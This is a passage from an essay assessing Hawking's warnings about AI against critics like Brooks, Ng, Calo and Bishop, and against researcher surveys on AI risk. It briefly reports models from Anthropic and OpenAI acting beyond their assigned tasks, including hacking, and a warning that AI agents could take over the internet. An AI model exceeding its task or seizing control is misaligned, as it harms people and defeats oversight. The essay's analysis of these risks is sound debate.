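Brooks's argument about gradual change is better. He expected people to deal with less capable machines before a superhuman one appeared, unlike in films, where such a machine arrives in a world otherwise like ours. He described these earlier machines as arrogant, then annoying, then grumpy, then belligerent, and expected people to adjust the machines and their surroundings at each stage. If he is right, Hawking's fear that there may be no second attempt is much less convincing. But people would have to notice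 the early failures and correct their causes, and a machine that behaved well only while it was weak would show few failures. Brooks also dismissed the hope of proving mathematically that AI is safe, writing that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without "a single theorem about horses". But horses have never been more intelligent than people, as the machines Hawking feared would be.

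Brooks also warned against mistaking performance for competence. People see a machine do one thing well and assume it can do everything else a person with that skill could do. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, Brooks (2015) observed that a program could correctly label a photograph of a baby with a stuffed toy and still be no help to a robot trying to pick the baby up. His example in the 2017 essay was a photograph of people playing Frisbee. A person who recognised the game could also say how far a Frisbee flies and whether it is edible, but the labelling systems of the day could not answer questions at all.

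### The timelines at the end of 2026

Any current chatbot can answer Brooks's questions about the Frisbee. He also wrote in 2017 that no program understood a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, a gap that has since closed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) acknowledged "real progress" in AI coding assistants, though he called it a narrow field. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes a description of programming as a profession in which the programmer's own contribution is "increasingly sparse". 80,000 Hours has long been worried about AI, but Brooks has no such leaning and agrees that the tools have improved quickly.

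Ng was right in 2015 that human-level AI needed new ideas, but wrong to suppose they were far off. As Brooks notes, the key paper behind today's large language models, the systems that power chatbots, appeared in June 2017, little more than two years after the Fusion interview. These models learn mainly from unlabelled text, so they are the kind of breakthrough Ng had said on Quora that he hoped for.

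For reasoning, language and programming, "centuries" was a bad forecast, and ITIF's estimate of a century was little better. Neither Brooks nor Atkinson has been strictly refuted, because people still dispute whether any system has reached human level in all areas. Ng's "hundreds" or "thousands" of years referred to AI turning evil, which is harder to test. But all three argued in the 2010s that the danger was too distant to worry about, and much of that distance has disappeared within a decade.

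Brooks's predictions about robots have been much more accurate. In 2018 he predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would show a robot able to get around almost any American home. In mid-2026 he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he had still not seen one, and he dismissed the demonstrations on film sets as "humanoid theater". A home robot called Neo attempts laundry and other chores, but a person in a virtual reality headset controls it from elsewhere. In December 2026 *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) described a machine from the French company Gobano Robotics that folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours. The company reported a success rate of 99.5 percent, but the robot folded only 68 percent as many towels as a human worker would have.

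In 2017 Brooks thought that real deployment of self-driving cars might come four to six decades after a German van first drove itself on a motorway in 1987, which would mean 2027 at the earliest. In August 2026 he reported in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that the driverless taxi company Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. He stresses that people still help the cars remotely when they get stuck. In 2014 he said that nobody was really trying to combine broad knowledge of the world with a robot's body, but companies have since begun to do so. Rogers's *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots* describes the company's effort to put its Gemini model inside humanoid robots.

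The difference between reasoning and robotics matters because Brooks had made dexterous hands part of his case. But his wording was "hands and/or other tools", and a machine that works through computers already has tools. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Whether or not he is right, slow progress in robotic tasks such as folding towels would not prevent such a takeover.

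Progress alone does not show that AI will be dangerous, since a system could write excellent software and still do exactly what its users want. Veiga also reports more relevant evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that models of theirs had acted beyond the tasks they were given, which in Anthropic's case involved hacking by three models. These incidents fall far short of the catastrophe Hawking warned about, and they fit Brooks's prediction that lesser troubles would come first. They also show that a machine can do harm nobody asked for even if nobody built it to be evil.

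### What Ng and Brooks think now

Ng has hardly changed his mind about extinction. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He accused the industry of stoking fear to gain publicity and shape regulation. This may be true of some companies, but Hawking had no AI company to protect from competitors.

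Ng had estimated the risk three years earlier, in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he gave to a US Senate forum in December 2023. He put the chance of a leading AI system adopting a goal that involved wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000 over a century. He gave less than 1 in 100 to the other leading systems failing to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than 1 in 100 to the first system gaining the means to kill everyone. Multiplying the three gives less than 1 in 10 million.

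Ng presented this as an illustration of the method and admitted that his assumptions were debatable. The method is sound if each figure is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. That makes the second figure doubtful, because systems built in similar ways might share the same fault. The result also depends heavily on the inputs. Invented chances of 10, 50 and 10 percent, for example, would give 1 in 200. Still, the statement improves on the Mars remark, because it allows for an AI that destroys humanity "accidentally" and lets critics dispute individual steps. Ng also asked Congress to fund government agencies to study such scenarios and estimate their probability, whereas in 2015 he had not known how anyone could work on the problem productively.

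His view of when human-level AI will arrive seems to have moved as well. In January 2026 he opened *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) by asking whether this would be the year of artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for human-level AI. He thought the term had become hype and proposed a test. According to Blockchain.News' *Andrew Ng Proposes Turing-AGI Test in 2026* (2026), a machine would pass if it could do several days of real computer work as well as a skilled person. The same year, Briefly ran the headline *Andrew Ng says AGI is decades away*.

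Ng is now less worried about AI replacing jobs, which he once thought was the more urgent problem. In 2016 he expected this to happen "in the next couple of years" and suggested a basic income or paying people to study. In May 2026 he opened an issue of his newsletter, The Batch (2026), with "There will be no AI jobpocalypse" and said that talk of mass unemployment was causing unnecessary fear.

Brooks admits that he did not foresee large language models, though in 2018 he predicted that a big new idea in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027. He expects robot hands to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. In his August 2026 essay, he argued that people confuse the speed of research with the speed at which technologies spread and change an economy, a much slower process that he says takes 50 years or more. When a reader suggested that AI might shorten this process, he replied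 that people had made the same mistake about every earlier technology.

Brooks does not think that language models are safe straight out of training. In the January scorecard, he wrote that they produce something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true, and that developers will have to build mechanisms around them "to keep them boxed in". He added that for most applications, nobody has invented those mechanisms yet. He was thinking of false citations and bad instructions rather than extinction, but he now expects controlling AI systems to be one of the field's main tasks over the next ten years.

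## The charge that Hawking was a celebrity speaking outside his field

Unlike Ng and Brooks, Hawking had not built AI systems. Some critics thought this was reason enough to discount his warning, or at least to wish he had kept quiet. Mike McRae, an Australian science writer, made this case two days after the BBC interview, in Skeptic's *Beware the Dystopian Visions of Celebrity Scientists* (2014). He complained of "expert-creep", by which he meant scientists famous in one discipline making public statements about another. He wrote that AI researchers already had to justify their work to people who asked them about Skynet, and that Hawking's musings would not help.

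A reader objected that Hawking had as much right as anyone to voice a worry, and that the experts could refute it if it was silly. McRae answered that he did not want to censor anybody, but that a celebrity and the average AI expert do not argue on equal terms, and that experts struggle to explain to a lay audience why an idea is wrong. He compared Hawking to doctors with no background in immunology who speak against vaccines.

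McRae was right about fame, since Hawking's most alarming sentence reached the most people with the least argument attached. But in making the comparison with vaccines, McRae assumed that Hawking was wrong, which he needed to show. A doctor who rejects vaccines contradicts a great many trials, while in 2014 nobody had comparable evidence about superhuman machines either way. McRae's one substantive argument was that Hawking expected a machine to get its drives from "a mystical awakening" and not from its code. Yet the BBC sentences McRae quoted describe a machine that redesigns itself, which requires no awakening. McRae also admitted that he had learned about AI in a crash course for a 2009 radio documentary, partly from researchers at the Australian National University. He was passing on what specialists had told him, much as Hawking was when he wrote with Stuart Russell.

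Brooks put the charge more bluntly in July 2017. AIwire (2017) quotes his remarks to TechCrunch, in which he named Hawking and the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, among those who called AI an existential threat, and said they had in common that "they don't work in AI themselves". Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reports the remark from a robotics event at MIT and gives his reason: "we know how hard it is to get anything to work at product level." People who build things do learn how far a demonstration is from a product, so his argument is relevant to how soon dangerous machines might arrive, but not to what they would do.

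Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the charge in an academic paper. The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk, the machines will not win* quotes an early version, in which he wrote that claims of an AI apocalypse came almost exclusively from people like Musk, Hawking and Bostrom "who possess no formal training in the field". Calo (2017) softened the sentence in the published version, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, attributing the explanation to what "some say" and writing that the three men "lack work experience in the field". His footnote cites Brooks's remark to TechCrunch, so his accusation is not independent of Brooks's.

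Even the softened version is weak, because in another footnote Calo counts Russell among "the handful of AI experts" who share the worry, and says he had heard "established computer scientists" voice some form of it at several events. Calo first argued that nothing in AI research showed how to model the whole intelligence of even a lower mammal. He then offered the inexperience of Hawking and other outsiders as an explanation for why they had missed this, not as a refutation.

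Calo also doubted that a machine could be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal, such as making paper clips, yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. But a narrow goal does not imply low ability. Chess programs, which Calo mentions, aim only to win and can beat anyone, which shows that the combination is possible within a game, though not that it is likely outside one. His main worry was that attention to a remote catastrophe would distract policymakers from the harm AI was already doing. That argument does not depend on who gives the warning, and Calo accepted that even a remote chance of catastrophe deserved some thought.

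Ford (2018) repeated the charge in *Architects of Intelligence*, writing that none of the prominent public figures who had given such warnings were "actual AI experts".

### Bishop and Carpenter

Mark Bishop, a specialist in cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London, responded to Hawking's warning in a December 2014 New Scientist article, *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*. He argued that computers will never replicate all human mental faculties.

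Bishop's first reason was that computers do not understand anything. He cited the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a program that answers questions about Chinese stories perfectly well without understanding a word of them. Bishop's second reason was that computers are not conscious. If running a program could make a robot feel something, he argued, countless minds would have to exist everywhere, even in a cup of tea, because the changing states of almost any object can be matched to the steps of a program. His third reason came from the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who held that mathematicians can establish truths through insight that no algorithm could reproduce.

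The first two reasons could be correct without weakening Hawking's warning. Searle assumes that the program gives good answers. A machine that designs better machines, or floods the valley to finish the dam, does so through its abilities, whether or not it understands or feels anything. Penrose's argument is more relevant, because it would limit what machines can do. Many logicians reject it because it requires mathematicians to know that their own reasoning is consistent, which they cannot prove. Even if Penrose is right, a machine without this one faculty might still outdo people in everything else that matters for power. Bishop himself concluded only that "some broader aspects of human mentality" would always elude AI.

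Bishop also thought Hawking was partly right. He belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and he feared that badly designed autonomous weapons, set against each other, could turn a dangerous situation into a catastrophe. He wrote that AI might threaten humanity's existence without becoming more intelligent than us. Hawking signed the letter against such weapons seven months later.

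Rollo Carpenter, the chatbot developer whom the BBC quoted as a contrast to Hawking, disagreed with him even less. Carpenter thought the computing power and algorithms for full AI were a long way off, but he expected full AI within a few decades and was betting that it would do good. In his Lisbon speech three years later, quoted in TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns AI could 'conceivably destroy' civilization*, Hawking reused Carpenter's sentence about being helped, sidelined or destroyed by a cleverer machine, changing little more than "it" to "AI".

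By 2017, Hawking was describing the uncertainty in the words of a practitioner who was supposedly his opponent. They disagreed mainly about which outcome to expect.

### What each claim requires

Computerworld reports that in Lisbon Hawking repeated his claim that computers can in theory surpass human intelligence. Bishop denied this, and knowing how to build AI does not settle who is right. Bishop based his case on the work of a philosopher and of Penrose, a mathematical physicist who had worked with Hawking on the theory of black holes. If Penrose's views are relevant to whether machines can think, Hawking's are too.

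Self-improvement is different, because it depends on how AI research goes, and Hawking had no first-hand knowledge of that. Researchers who have that knowledge are divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them were asked about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent put the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession at only 10 percent two years after machines first matched people at every task, and at 60 percent after thirty years. These answers fit the "may" in Hawking's Reddit reply better than the "would" in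 his BBC interview.

Hawking's warning about misaligned goals drew on Russell and Omohundro, who both worked in AI. Grace and colleagues showed survey respondents Russell's summary of the danger, and 54 percent called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, which gives some support to Ng's position.

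Whether to pay for safety research is a question of priorities. Researchers have useful knowledge about it but not the final say. Their views have moved towards Hawking's, with the share who wanted society to give such research more priority rising from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023.

Hawking was not an AI researcher, but he wrote with Russell, who is one, and advised the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Through this work he took much of his argument from AI researchers, so a critic who rejects it because of Hawking's job still has to answer the same argument from Russell.

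### Who can predict the date

Experience of building AI should matter most for predicting when it will arrive, the question on which Hawking said least. But in 2014 Brooks had undercut his own authority on timing by citing a study of 95 past predictions. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reported that experts contradicted each other considerably and that their predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". Both groups most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. If the study was right, experience of building AI did not help anyone predict dates, and Brooks could hardly fault Hawking for lacking it.

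The comparison with laypeople was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. Brooks and I. J. Good were each counted as both. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

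Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among AI researchers, 27 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 23 percent more than 75 years ahead. Among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, 13 percent fell in the nearer range and 50 percent in the farther one. Researchers working specifically on human-level AI expected it soonest, with 54 percent in the nearer range and 8 percent in the farther one. The data are very sparse, but they suggest that laypeople expected AI later than specialists did.

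In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of safety research wrote that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted to start the research early because they thought it would take several decades. So Brooks's explanation that outsiders worry because they underestimate how difficult AI is does not fit everyone he had in mind.

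The only part of the 2012 study that still holds up is its finding that experts disagree with each other, and later surveys give more reason to distrust their dates. In 2022, researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and a year later that date had moved to 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, which ought to mean nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. They acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting".

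### What the experts believed in 2016

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, used a survey to try to settle whether AI experts shared the fear of superintelligent AI. His September 2016 article in MIT Technology Review, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, attacked Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* drew on surveys of expert opinion. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported one of these surveys, in which the median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050.

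AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent one question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, all researchers with long records in the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41 percent) answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never.

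Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. He had treated the answer "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that those who chose it were not worried. Russell had chosen that answer himself, although he was worried. Dafoe and Russell also noted that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

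Bostrom, by contrast, had asked about harm. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the highly cited AI researchers who responded saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Those categories cover more than extinction, so the result does not show that most of these researchers shared Hawking's fear, but it is stronger evidence against Etzioni's headline than his own data are for it.

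In his published response, Etzioni did not answer the objection about his question. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and wrote that on the remaining differences "time will tell".

A larger survey from the same year suggests that AI researchers were worried too. In 2016 the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction, if machines came to outperform people at every task. Brooks and Calo made their remarks about outsiders the next year.

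### Expert opinion since then

The best-known change is among the founders of deep learning, who can't be accused of speaking outside their field. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed the mild letter of January 2015. In 2024 they were the first two of 25 authors, including Russell, on the *Science* article "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which Grace and colleagues cite as an example of concern about existential risk.

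Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for the same work, thinks they are wrong. Calo quotes his quip that computers do not have testosterone, meaning that a wish to dominate does not come with intelligence. Ng remains a sceptic too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of the risk as effectively zero and that of Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, as 99 percent. People of equal standing disagree so widely that a reader has to look at their reasons.

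Surveys at least show how common each view is. In the 2023 survey the median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was still 5 percent, and seniority made little difference. Grace and colleagues also asked 1,321 respondents directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was again 5 percent, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave much higher figures. Hawking could fairly cite these estimates, while McRae could fairly cite the 55 percent of those asked who thought that people's concerns about AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.

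Only 15 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part in their survey. Those who fear AI may have been more likely to answer, although Grace and colleagues paid participants and found no large bias of this kind when they checked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who objected that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The views of skilled forecasters don't clearly support the worried either. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, people with strong forecasting records gave a median chance of 0.38 percent that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, against 3 percent for AI experts.

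The newest large survey found less concern. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers, about 4 percent of the 99,516 people they had emailed because they had written AI papers. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the survey. Of the respondents, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Asked in an open question what one thing worried them most, only 3 percent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation.

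O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention extinction receives, and they criticise the 2023 survey for requiring probabilities that hide how uncertain researchers are. But the two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. Respondents to the 2023 survey also ranked false information as the most concerning of eleven possible harms. O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at another 4 percent, and Hawking's fear of competent machines with the wrong goals could fit either category.

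The paper came out in March 2026, but its respondents answered in June and July 2024, before more than two years of rapid progress. Even then, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. About 5 percent of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. The doubters were five times as likely to worry most about hype.
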